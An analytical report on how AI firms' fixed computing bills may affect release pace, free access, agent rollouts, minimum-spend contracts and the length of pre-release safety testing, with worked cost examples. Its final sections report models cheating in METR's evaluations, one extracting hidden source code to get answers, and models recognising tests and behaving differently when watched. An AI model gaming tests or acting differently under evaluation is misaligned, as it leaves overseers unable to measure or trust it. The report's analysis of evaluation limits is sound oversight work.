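Fixed bills could give a firm with idle chips a much stronger reason to release a model that sells more at a lower price. Take the earlier example of a firm that sells 70 units of computing a week at $1.5 million each, and suppose that its new model sells for $1.2 million. If the firm has a take-or-pay contract and no other use for its spare units, it must sell 17.5 more units a week to earn as much as before. If it instead pays $1 million for each unit it uses, it earns only $200,000 on each sale at the new price and must sell 105 more.

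This calculation assumes that the new model costs as much to run as the old one, but falling running costs would give any firm a reason to cut prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer tokens, so that customers can do more "within your usage limits". This efficiency is most useful to a firm that is short of computing capacity. Google seems to have been short in September 2026, when it restricted its older Gemini 2.5 models to developers who already used them, citing the need to keep enough capacity available.

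### AI that helps to build AI

Firms could also be releasing models faster because AI now does part of the work of building them. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at public prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. 虎嗅网, which relays these figures from an OpenAI report, adds that each active researcher was running 1.68 times as many experiments on average as in the previous year's baseline period.

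If only the number of experiments limited the pace of releases, an increase of that size would cut a 75-day gap to about 45 days. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Other factors may have limited the pace, including OpenAI's pause that September in training and evaluating its strongest models for safety work. Researchers may also have used the extra experiments to make each model better. AI assistance could help explain the many cheaper models of late 2026, but the growth in agent use came too late to explain why flagship releases sped up in 2025.

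### The launch of GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 in two versions, the flagship Astra and a cheaper model called Sol. It had released GPT-6 Astra two and a half months earlier, and three sets of cheaper GPT-6 models in between.

Astra did well on standard tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 62 points on its overall index, second to Fable 5.2's 65. Its average cost per task was $4, compared with $26.54 for Fable 5.2. These figures appear in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a review of the launch by the Chinese technology publication 极客公园. On tests of coding agents, however, Astra only matched GPT-6 Astra.

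Several people who had tried the model before launch disliked it. Eight minutes after it came out, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer advised against using it. The developer Theo Browne published an essay on why he hated it, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had usually been patient with new models, found it erratic and thought it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no clear improvement. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold on* (Keverenge, 2026) lists complaints that the model got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing a task and gave confusing answers.

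OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements, and acknowledged that it could still make the model better to use. The late changes suggest a tight schedule, but a firm may adjust a model until launch day even when it has plenty of time, and OpenAI has not published its original launch date. The poor reviews therefore don't show that it released the model early, let alone that it did so because of its computing bill.

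The new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a small share of spending on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many firms' models. Its share of estimated spending was 5.9% in the week to 3 December, according to 虎嗅网. GPT-6 Astra had reached 23.9% at the same point after its own launch. The 20% price cut explains only a little of the difference, since the same usage at the old price would have come to about 7% of spending. OpenRouter doesn't cover ChatGPT subscriptions, so these figures are weak evidence of ordinary users' demand.

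The competition had also become stronger. GPT-6 Astra had matched Anthropic's best public model on the Artificial Analysis index at 40% of the cost per task. By November, OpenAI faced Google's Gemini 4 models and Opus 5.5, which took 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter in its fourth week. A release in November could therefore bring in far fewer customers than the same release in early September would have.

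### OpenAI's flat autumn revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to anonymous sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the Journal's report. Revenue had grown by about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

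The Journal's sources partly blamed the reception of GPT-6.2 for the flat period in October and November, but OpenAI released the model 48 days into those 61 days, so it can't explain most of the period. The weak sales before then are more likely due to Opus 5.5, which came out in late September, and Gemini 4 Argon, which followed in mid-October. A better GPT-6.2 might have restarted growth in late November.

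Annualised revenue is also an imprecise measure. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Landymore says it combines subscription income with a projection, based on recent data, of how much customers will use the products.

The effect on OpenAI's capacity is uncertain because customers can use more computing without spending more when prices fall. If OpenAI's average price dropped by 10% over those two months, flat revenue would mean that usage rose by 11%. But if new chips arrived faster than usage grew, OpenAI would have had more spare capacity in November than in the spring, when it closed its video generator to free up chips. A firm with spare capacity and a fixed bill could face pressure to release something new, though GPT-6.2 shows that a new model may not bring in enough extra customers to relieve that pressure.

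OpenAI also looked for new ways to sell the models it already had. On 1 and 2 December it expanded partnerships with Amazon's cloud business and the software company Salesforce. It also reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool now owned by Elon Musk and renamed Grok Build. New sales channels can keep chips busy running models that OpenAI has already tested and released.

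In its reply to Forlini, OpenAI said that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, advertising was "scaling rapidly", and its business was becoming more diverse. It also pointed to its cybersecurity products. The growth in business revenue came before the flat period, so it doesn't answer the report about October and November. Advertising did grow during the autumn, from $2 billion to $3 billion a year in less than a month, according to the company. But the $3 billion figure is a full-year projection from sales on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days in the United States, and even so it equals only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

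OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from investors. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last nearly three years at the 2026 rate, so it could afford to hold back its next model for a few months even if revenue stayed flat.

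## Free access and agents as uses for capacity

About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and about 100 million of them pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). If OpenAI had idle chips, it could use them quickly by letting the other 1.1 billion do more for free. It could also offer agents to more subscribers, since a single agent can use as much computing as dozens of chat replies. Neither step requires a new flagship model, so OpenAI could take both without changing its release dates.

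### When a free user is worth serving

A firm gains by serving a free user if

a + qL > hv

Here, a is the monthly advertising revenue from the user, q is the chance that the user subscribes in a given month, and L is the profit the firm expects from a new subscriber. The user uses h units of computing a month, and v is what the firm saves or earns on an unsold unit, as in the cost-of-delay formula.

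OpenAI's advertising brings in at most about $3 billion a year, or 23 cents a month for each of its 1.1 billion free users. Suppose that one free user in 1,000 subscribes each month and that each new subscriber is worth $120 in profit. That adds 12 cents, so the average free user is worth 35 cents a month. If researchers or paying customers could use the same computing, and it is worth 50 cents to them, the firm loses 15 cents a month on each free user, or $165 million in total. If the chips would otherwise be idle and are already paid for, the firm gains 35 cents a month on each free user, or $385 million in total.

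So if the claim is right, firms will raise free limits when they have spare capacity and lower them when they run short. But a firm with idle chips may still keep its limits low, because people who get enough for free have no reason to subscribe. If higher limits led 5% of ChatGPT's subscribers, paying an average of $15 a month, to cancel, OpenAI would lose $75 million a month. A strict limit that stays the same for a year may therefore be a way to sell subscriptions. A limit imposed suddenly, or only at busy hours, is better evidence of a shortage.

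### Changes to free access since 2025

OpenAI and Google announced these four well-known changes in 2025:

| Date | Change | Capacity at the time | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | OpenAI limits free users to three ChatGPT images a day | Short: Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting" | Yes |
| 3 April | OpenAI offers students in the US and Canada its $20 Plus plan free through May | Short: Altman had just warned that a lack of capacity would delay releases | No |
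| 4 November | OpenAI starts offering people in India its cheap Go plan free for a year | Probably short | No |
| 28 November | OpenAI limits free users of Sora to six videos a day, and Google cuts free images from its Nano Banana Pro model from three a day to two | Short: both firms cited heavy demand | Yes |

Both cuts applied to images and video, which usually take much more computing than text. The cuts fit the prediction, but they show only that firms ration free use in a shortage, as they would under any kind of contract. Stronger evidence would be a firm raising its free limits because a new data centre had opened ahead of demand, and none of these changes is a clear example.

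The student offer is easier to explain by rivalry than by idle chips, because Anthropic had launched a version of Claude for universities the day before. The offer also ran through the exam season, when students might form a habit they would later pay to continue. In the formula, OpenAI may have expected a high q, which can make a free user worth serving even when computing is scarce.

Rivals were also competing for users in India. In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity gave customers of the phone company Airtel a free year of its service. Google announced a free offer through Airtel's competitor Jio two days after OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI's leaders had described computing supply as their main constraint at a developer event that October, according to VentureBeat.

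Time zones offer some support for the claim here. In winter, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. in India is 10:30 p.m. to 10:30 a.m. in New York, so a firm could be short of chips during the American working day and still have some to spare for Indian users. OpenAI didn't give this as its reason, and showing that the offer used spare capacity would require hourly usage figures.

Advertising weakens the link between free access and idle chips, because ad revenue can pay for computing that the firm could have used elsewhere. OpenAI began testing ads on free users and Go subscribers in the United States in February 2026. It had postponed work on advertising during the "code red", which Fortune describes as an eight-week effort. The postponement suggests that covering the computing bill was not OpenAI's most urgent concern, since advertising would have been a new source of revenue.

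Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said on 3 December 2026 that investors' second-biggest concern, after trust, was how the company would earn money from its free users, 虎嗅网 reports. Investors with that concern would want OpenAI to earn more from each free user, not just attract more of them.

### OpenAI's revenue memo

On the same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo, which Bloomberg first reported, that "time-discounted revenue" would replace user numbers as the company's most important measure. This is the present value of the revenue that OpenAI expects to earn in future. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy" measure because such measures "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

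Brockman asked all staff to consider a project's direct effect on revenue before starting it. He wrote that most projects should aim for results within about six months because two years is "an eternity in AI". He made exceptions for some long-term work, such as using AI to develop drugs. OpenAI would also keep its general reasoning models at the frontier, which he expected to be the most important foundation of revenue over the next two years.

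The memo attributed the change to the company's planned stock-market listing in 2027. Brockman expected outsiders to examine OpenAI's business figures more closely once it was public. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him telling staff to "lean into" pressures that make for a disciplined business but resist those that "get in the way of the mission". This reasoning fits the investor explanation for haste better than the computing-contract explanation, although investors may care about revenue partly because the contracts are so large. OpenAI had also just missed its internal revenue target.

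Brockman, OpenAI's president, did connect revenue with computing. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, quotes him as saying that the more efficiently OpenAI uses its compute, "the more we can put compute to revenue-generating purposes". That is true of a company whose chips are busy, but if many of OpenAI's chips were idle, it could use those to earn revenue without becoming more efficient. Brockman's reasoning therefore suggests that computing was still scarce at OpenAI in December, or at least that he thought so.

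The new measure could still make staff hurry. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost the firm $10 million in profit if it paid by use and $30 million if it had idle take-or-pay chips. The delay reduced revenue by $30 million in both cases, because revenue is counted before computing costs are subtracted. Managers judged only on revenue would therefore act as if the firm had idle chips that it had already paid for, even if it paid by use.

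Discounting adds much less pressure. OpenAI's discount rate isn't public, but at 20% a year, $100 million is worth $91 million today if it arrives in six months and $69 million if it arrives in two years. That difference could easily change which projects a manager chooses. But a one-week delay lowers the value of a postponed payment by only about 0.35%, so discounting alone would rarely justify skipping a week of tests.

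The business consultant Neely (2026) writes in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* that ChatGPT keeps its free and cheap plans under the memo. But Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build a new ability for people and companies that can pay "before we can bring it to everyone". A person familiar with the company's plans told Bloomberg that OpenAI still intended to increase its weekly users.

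Pressure to pay bills may therefore narrow early access to new abilities. A firm short of both money and chips will first serve the customers who pay most for each unit of computing, and free users last. This is the opposite of the broader deployment that the claim predicts, though the firm may still want to reach its best customers as soon as possible.

Narrower access could make a release safer, since faults may be found while 100 million people have the new ability instead of 1.2 billion. But businesses often connect AI models to their own files, code and payment systems. A mistake there can do more damage than a bad answer to a free user, so the number of users is a poor measure of the risk.

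Three months earlier, in September, Altman had given safety as a reason for delaying the stock-market listing. He told Fortune that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business", and that people should be glad it was willing not to race ahead. Yildirim goes too far in concluding from the memo that safety is no longer the key priority, because a memo about business measures can be expected to concentrate on business. Still, OpenAI is a private company telling its staff to prepare for public investors, so it has already accepted some of the pressure that Altman said he wanted to avoid.

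### Why agents use so much computing

A chat reply usually takes one run of the model. An agent runs the model again after each step, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and each time the model has to take in the earlier steps as well as the latest result. If the agent starts with s tokens of instructions and adds k tokens at each step, the model reads this many tokens over n steps:

ns + kn(n − 1)/2

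The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, half of which the model writes itself. In 30 steps, the model reads 495,000 tokens and writes 15,000. For a single chat reply from the same starting point, it would read 2,000 tokens and write 500, so the agent's task uses about 200 times as many. A 60-step task would use nearly four times as many tokens as the 30-step one.

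Cost rises more slowly than the token count, because reading is cheaper than writing and a firm can store its processing of earlier text (prompt caching). At Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, the chat reply costs 3.6 cents and the 30-step task costs $4.56. If reading stored text costs a tenth of the usual price, the task costs about $1.22, or 34 times as much as the reply.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. These measured multiples are much lower than in the invented example, probably because a chat often includes several replies and many agent tasks take fewer than 30 steps. The figures also predate the agents of late 2026, many of which can work for hours.

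Agents can also work while their users sleep. A person has to read each chat reply before asking another question, which limits how much computing one person can use in a day. An agent that watches an inbox or compares prices overnight doesn't have this limit, so it could use capacity that a new chatbot would leave idle during quiet hours. If a firm has idle take-or-pay chips, agents are one of the first products it should want to sell.

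Free users are a poor market for agents unless the chips would otherwise be idle. If a chat reply costs a quarter of a cent to serve, 23 cents a month in advertising revenue covers about 90 replies, but fewer than three agent tasks that each cost 34 times as much as a reply.

Businesses pay far more for agents. In the third quarter of 2026, users of Anthropic's business plan who didn't use its coding agent, Claude Code, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, 虎嗅网 reports from Anthropic's filing. These heavy users might have spent a lot on AI anyway, but the difference helps explain why a firm that wants revenue from scarce chips would offer agents to businesses first.

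### The rollout of Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, often without being asked. Meta had released a similar agent, Muse, a few weeks earlier. The launch of Dots was usually explained by this rivalry, as in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) and *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI announced more than 20 products that day, so Dots was part of a planned event as well as an answer to Meta.

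At first, only subscribers to the more expensive plans got Dots. On the day of the launch, OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan and reduced what its $200 plan included, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, thought these changes were more revealing than Dots itself, because always-on agents cost a lot to run. The reduced $200 plan is another sign of a shortage of computing capacity.

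OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, 64 days after the launch. *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the rollout was worldwide. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Dots as needing a lot of computing and reports that OpenAI said improved efficiency let it offer them more widely. OpenAI's explanation implies that computing had limited the rollout.

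The December expansion partly fits the claim, because a firm that learns to do the same work with fewer chips has spare capacity to fill. But a firm that paid only for the capacity it used would also offer a product more widely once it became cheaper to run, so the efficiency gain explains the decision even without the contracts.

If a tenth of ChatGPT's 100 million subscribers ran one 30-step agent task a day, they would use as much computing, measured by cost, as 340 million chat replies. That is equivalent to about 14% of ChatGPT's daily traffic in mid-2025, which was about 2.5 billion messages. The extra use might not add any revenue, because subscribers who pay a flat $20 aren't charged more for running an agent every day. 虎嗅网 makes the same point about heavier use in general, which raises OpenAI's costs but not its revenue unless the subscriber moves to a more expensive plan.

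OpenAI released Dots in the order that Brockman's memo describes. Subscribers to the more expensive plans got the agents first, $20 subscribers waited about two months, and the December expansion didn't include free users. That expansion came the day before the memo, so OpenAI was already following this order when Brockman described it.

Muse spread faster. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That averages more than 200,000 new accounts a day, although people can open accounts without using them.

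Meta may fit the claim better than OpenAI does. It has large computing contracts and its own data centres, and it can use that capacity to run products for the billions of people who already use its apps. But it can also use the chips for research or to choose the advertisements that bring in most of its revenue. Without knowing how much of Meta's capacity was idle in September, outsiders can't tell whether Muse was a way to use spare chips or a new business that needed more chips.

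Agents also need other companies' permission, and spare computing capacity doesn't help to get it. In December the Singaporean bank OCBC blocked Muse and other agents from its banking platform. Each connected account also adds to the testing needed before release.

### Assistants in office software

Google and Microsoft already had a quicker way to reach many users, which was to add assistants to office software that people were paying for. In January 2025 Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as a separate $20 addition to its office software and included it in business subscriptions. One common plan rose from $12 to $14 per user a month. In the same week, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its office plans for households, raised the price by $3 a month and limited how much each subscriber could use the assistant.

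Microsoft told investors later that month that it was short of AI capacity. Limiting Copilot use makes sense in a shortage, but a firm trying to fill idle chips would have encouraged unlimited use. Bundling earns the most when everyone pays and few people use the product, so it can raise revenue without using much computing capacity.

OpenAI has tried to enter the same market. In September, alongside Dots, it presented a possible competitor to Google's office software. 虎嗅网 reports that in December the software company Salesforce agreed to make ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, available to all its developers and office staff. Deals like this can spread agents widely without free access, because employees may try an agent their company has already paid for even if they would never have bought it themselves.

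### Minimum-spend contracts

Minimum-spend contracts are take-or-pay contracts for the AI firms' own customers, who promise to pay a set amount over a year or more. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer them.

If customers committed to pay an AI firm enough to cover its fixed computing bill, the firm would have less reason to hurry. Anthropic is still far from that point. By mid-2026, its customers had committed to pay it less than a sixth of what it owed for computing in the year from October.

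Large customers are the most likely to sign. More than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic over $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them paid over $10 million, according to filing figures reported by 虎嗅网. Together they must have spent at least $4.15 billion, and probably much more.

These contracts can pass the pressure on to the customer. If a company has promised to spend $12 million a year on AI and is using only $9 million worth, its managers have a reason to give agents more work, perhaps including work they haven't checked the agents can do safely. The contracts weaken the AI firm's own incentive to release a new model, but customers may still deploy existing models faster and more broadly.

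A customer that paid for $12 million of usage but used only $9 million worth will probably commit to less when its contract ends, so the AI firm also has a reason to help customers find more uses before then. On 1 December, for example, OpenAI and Amazon agreed to send engineers to help businesses put AI systems into operation. Better support can increase use without a new model, though a stronger model shortly before renewal would help too.

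Some customers don't want to commit for several years. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, says "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because any developer might suddenly overtake the others. Neely advises buyers to agree in advance on how prices can change at renewal, how long the commitment lasts and how easily they can move their data elsewhere.

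### Customers' resistance to rising bills

Businesses were also questioning what they already spent on AI. Altman told the television channel CNBC in 2026 that concern about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Small savings make a large bill harder to defend, though AI may still be a good investment if it helps a company sell more.

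An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. That would have been about a third of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about an eighth of the average in the second. The story is weak evidence because it has no named client or date, but agents do make such an accident easier. A group of agents can keep running up charges overnight, whereas an employee sending chat messages would notice after a few hundred.

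Matt Rogers, chief executive of the home-appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thought some freely available models were as good as the expensive ones. The effect of such a switch on deployment depends on how the AI firm responds. If customers use fewer tokens and the firm doesn't replace the lost demand, it will have the idle chips that the claim requires. If it cuts prices to keep those customers, the chips may stay in use while revenue falls, and more free users would only add to its costs.

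Estrada (2026) reports in *4 questions that reveal if your AI spend is paying off* that OpenAI's Friar argued that finance chiefs should look at the work AI completes instead of the cost per token. Friar has an obvious interest in persuading them, but the advice is reasonable. A model that costs twice as much per token is cheaper overall if it finishes the job with a third as many tokens.

OpenAI also offered developers a session on lowering their AI costs, including by using prompt caching and choosing a better model for each task. Customers who follow that advice use less computing for the same work. A firm with many idle chips might still give customers this advice if it feared losing them, but the advice is more obviously useful to a firm that can sell the freed capacity to someone else.

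## How long models are tested before release

OpenAI gave safety testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was sometimes giving testers less than a week with a new model. The figures published since then are too few to show whether testing has become shorter or longer.

### From training to release

A developer can start testing a model before training ends by using a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through. The main steps are below. Some overlap, and a bad result can send the model back for more training.

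| Step | What it involves | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Setting the model tasks in areas such as biology, hacking and AI research | More compute, because many tasks can run at once |
| Attempts to provoke misuse | Trying to trick the model into giving help it should refuse | More staff, or compute for automated attacks |
| Outside evaluation | Independent groups run their own tests and question the developer | Earlier access, or more staff at those groups |
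| Fixes | Retraining the model, or adding filters and account checks | Compute for retraining, once engineers know the cause |
| Retests | Repeating the tests on the changed version | More compute |
| Sign-off | Senior staff read the results and decide | Very little |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a wide range of tests. Some involve jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its rules, or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. In another, OpenAI gave the model difficult hacking problems along with a tempting target it was supposed to leave alone. The company also simulated its own staff's coding work to forecast how the model might misbehave in real use.

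Sign-off at OpenAI starts with the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff. The group reads one report on the model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In April 2025, the group found that o3 did not reach the "High" level of danger in any of the three areas OpenAI tracks. A model that does reach that level needs adequate safeguards before release.

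A fixed computing bill could affect this decision more easily than it could a test result. The leaders who can overrule the group also have to find the money for it, and they would know roughly how much another week's delay would cost.

### Steps that more computing can shorten

Suppose testing takes 30 days, of which automated tests take 12 and work by people takes 18. If the steps follow one another and the automated tests divide evenly among chips, then m times as many chips would reduce the total to

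18 + 12/m days

Doubling the chips cuts the total to 24 days and quadrupling them cuts it to 21, but no number of chips can bring it below 18.

A firm with idle take-or-pay chips can get this speed-up almost free. In the earlier example, such a firm lost $30 million for each week of delay, so finishing six days sooner would save it about $26 million, even if it ran every test. A shorter testing period at a firm with spare chips therefore doesn't by itself show that the firm tested less.

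Tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, suggest that staff time is often scarcer than compute. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It analysed 385 attempts at its main sets of tasks and allowed the model up to 32 million tokens for each. The attempts therefore used at most 12.3 billion tokens, which would cost $123,000 at $10 per million. A day's delay costs the invented firm more than $4 million.

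METR's staff then had to check the results. An automated monitor flagged 27 of the 385 attempts as possible cheating, and staff read them and confirmed 14. They also examined many failed attempts and found seven faulty or unclear tasks. They scored two other tasks, both long software projects, by hand.

Extra chips also don't make a single long attempt finish much sooner. If an agent needs ten hours to complete a task, a developer who runs a thousand copies at once still has to wait ten hours for the first result. This matters more as agents take on longer tasks.

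### The Financial Times report of April 2025

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of a Financial Times report, says that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate OpenAI's models, and that the company was putting fewer resources into testing. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares those few days with the six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Some researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping someone make a biological weapon.

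When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The new version combined automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder. Automation could explain part of the reduction in testing time, and perhaps in staff effort. It would not address the complaint about biological weapons if OpenAI had stopped running some of the tests for that risk.

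The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 started a new generation, while many later models are updates to earlier ones that testers already know well. The six months may also cover the whole testing programme, and the few days may cover one group's access to one version. Even so, eight sources are hard to dismiss, and an experienced tester's objection is stronger evidence than the number of days.

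### METR's access in 2025

METR reported that it received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025, and that this was an earlier version than the one the public got.

In April, METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the model use tools, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that o3 would have performed better if more effort had gone into the testing, so its results may have understated what the model could do. The news site TechCrunch later corrected the impression, given by press coverage, that METR had less time for o3 than for o1, an earlier OpenAI model. *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* repeats the correction.

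The most detailed record is the log that METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4th | OpenAI gives METR an early checkpoint |
| 7th | OpenAI gives it another checkpoint |
| 10th | OpenAI answers METR's most important questions about the model |
| 11th | OpenAI says the checkpoint of the 7th is the final one |
| 12th | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests |
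| 14th | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19th | METR publishes the report |

METR says its evaluation took two weeks, but it spent much less time on the final model. Apart from a few results for the early checkpoint, everything in the published report comes from tests run after the warning on the 12th. That left METR two days to produce new results for its preliminary report and a week until publication.

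METR had access to this model for longer than it had to GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had signed its contract with Oracle in between. This suggests that growing commitments don't always shorten testing, but two models are far too few to establish a trend, and one of them was built only for coding.

### Figures for 2026

METR lists its evaluation reports by date in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The table compares those dates with the models' release dates and leaves out evaluations METR did without the developer's involvement.

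| Model | Release | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 86 days later |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 132 days later |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Same day |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 39 days later |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 13 days earlier |
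| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Same day |

Outside reports have started to come out earlier relative to a model's public release. Those on GPT-4o and the two older Claude models came out weeks or months after the public could use the models, too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt them at launch. The report on GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the general release, though OpenAI let selected customers try the model before then.

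METR's reports now cover fewer flagships, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 13 flagships in 2025, and METR published reports on four of them in partnership with the developer. The three companies released another 13 between January and early December 2026, and METR's list includes only one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol. (Opus 5.5 isn't counted as a flagship because it was not Anthropic's top model.) METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's reasoning, but its report doesn't give the number of days METR had access.

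The other 12 may still have had outside testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes evaluations by Apollo and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI published that card on launch day, so these groups must have done at least some of their work beforehand. OpenAI also published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day that model launched.

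METR has partly moved from testing individual models to assessing companies. It carried out broader risk assessments in February and March 2026, and again between August and October. It also designed its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to cover six more months of development at OpenAI, provided no breakthrough occurred. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out within those six months. A firm that releases updates every two months may reasonably rely on one thorough assessment for several of them, as long as the updates are small.

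A lack of staff may also explain some of the gaps. METR measures many public models without a partnership, but according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, limited capacity can delay a measurement until after release or cause METR to skip a model. Releases have become more frequent, so an outside group of fixed size will have less time for each one, even with generous access from every developer.

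METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why days are a poor measure

Extra days are not much use if testers can't interpret the results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more often than any other public model it had tried with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

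| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | About 2.7 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | Not given |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | About 3.8 hours |

For the older model, the choice changed the estimate by about 40%. For the newer one, the estimate changed more than twentyfold, and METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable. Another week of the same tests would probably have produced more cheating. METR instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the newer model was not far ahead of its competitors.

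Rare misbehaviour can escape a short set of tests. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through three invented scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die. The model behaved well in all 30 runs. But a model that misbehaved in 1% of such runs would have a 74% chance of passing all 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need about

3 / (p(1 − r)) runs

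If a model would misbehave in one of every 1,000 real uses and never recognises a test, 3,000 test runs are enough to reveal the problem. If it recognises 90% of tests and therefore passes them, testers need 30,000 runs. With enough chips they could still do this in a day or two, so automation can make a short testing period much more thorough than it looks. But if the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the problem.

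The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was in a test. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing this down, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. METR thinks outsiders can't settle such questions through ordinary testing before release, because they would need to see the developer's internal systems.

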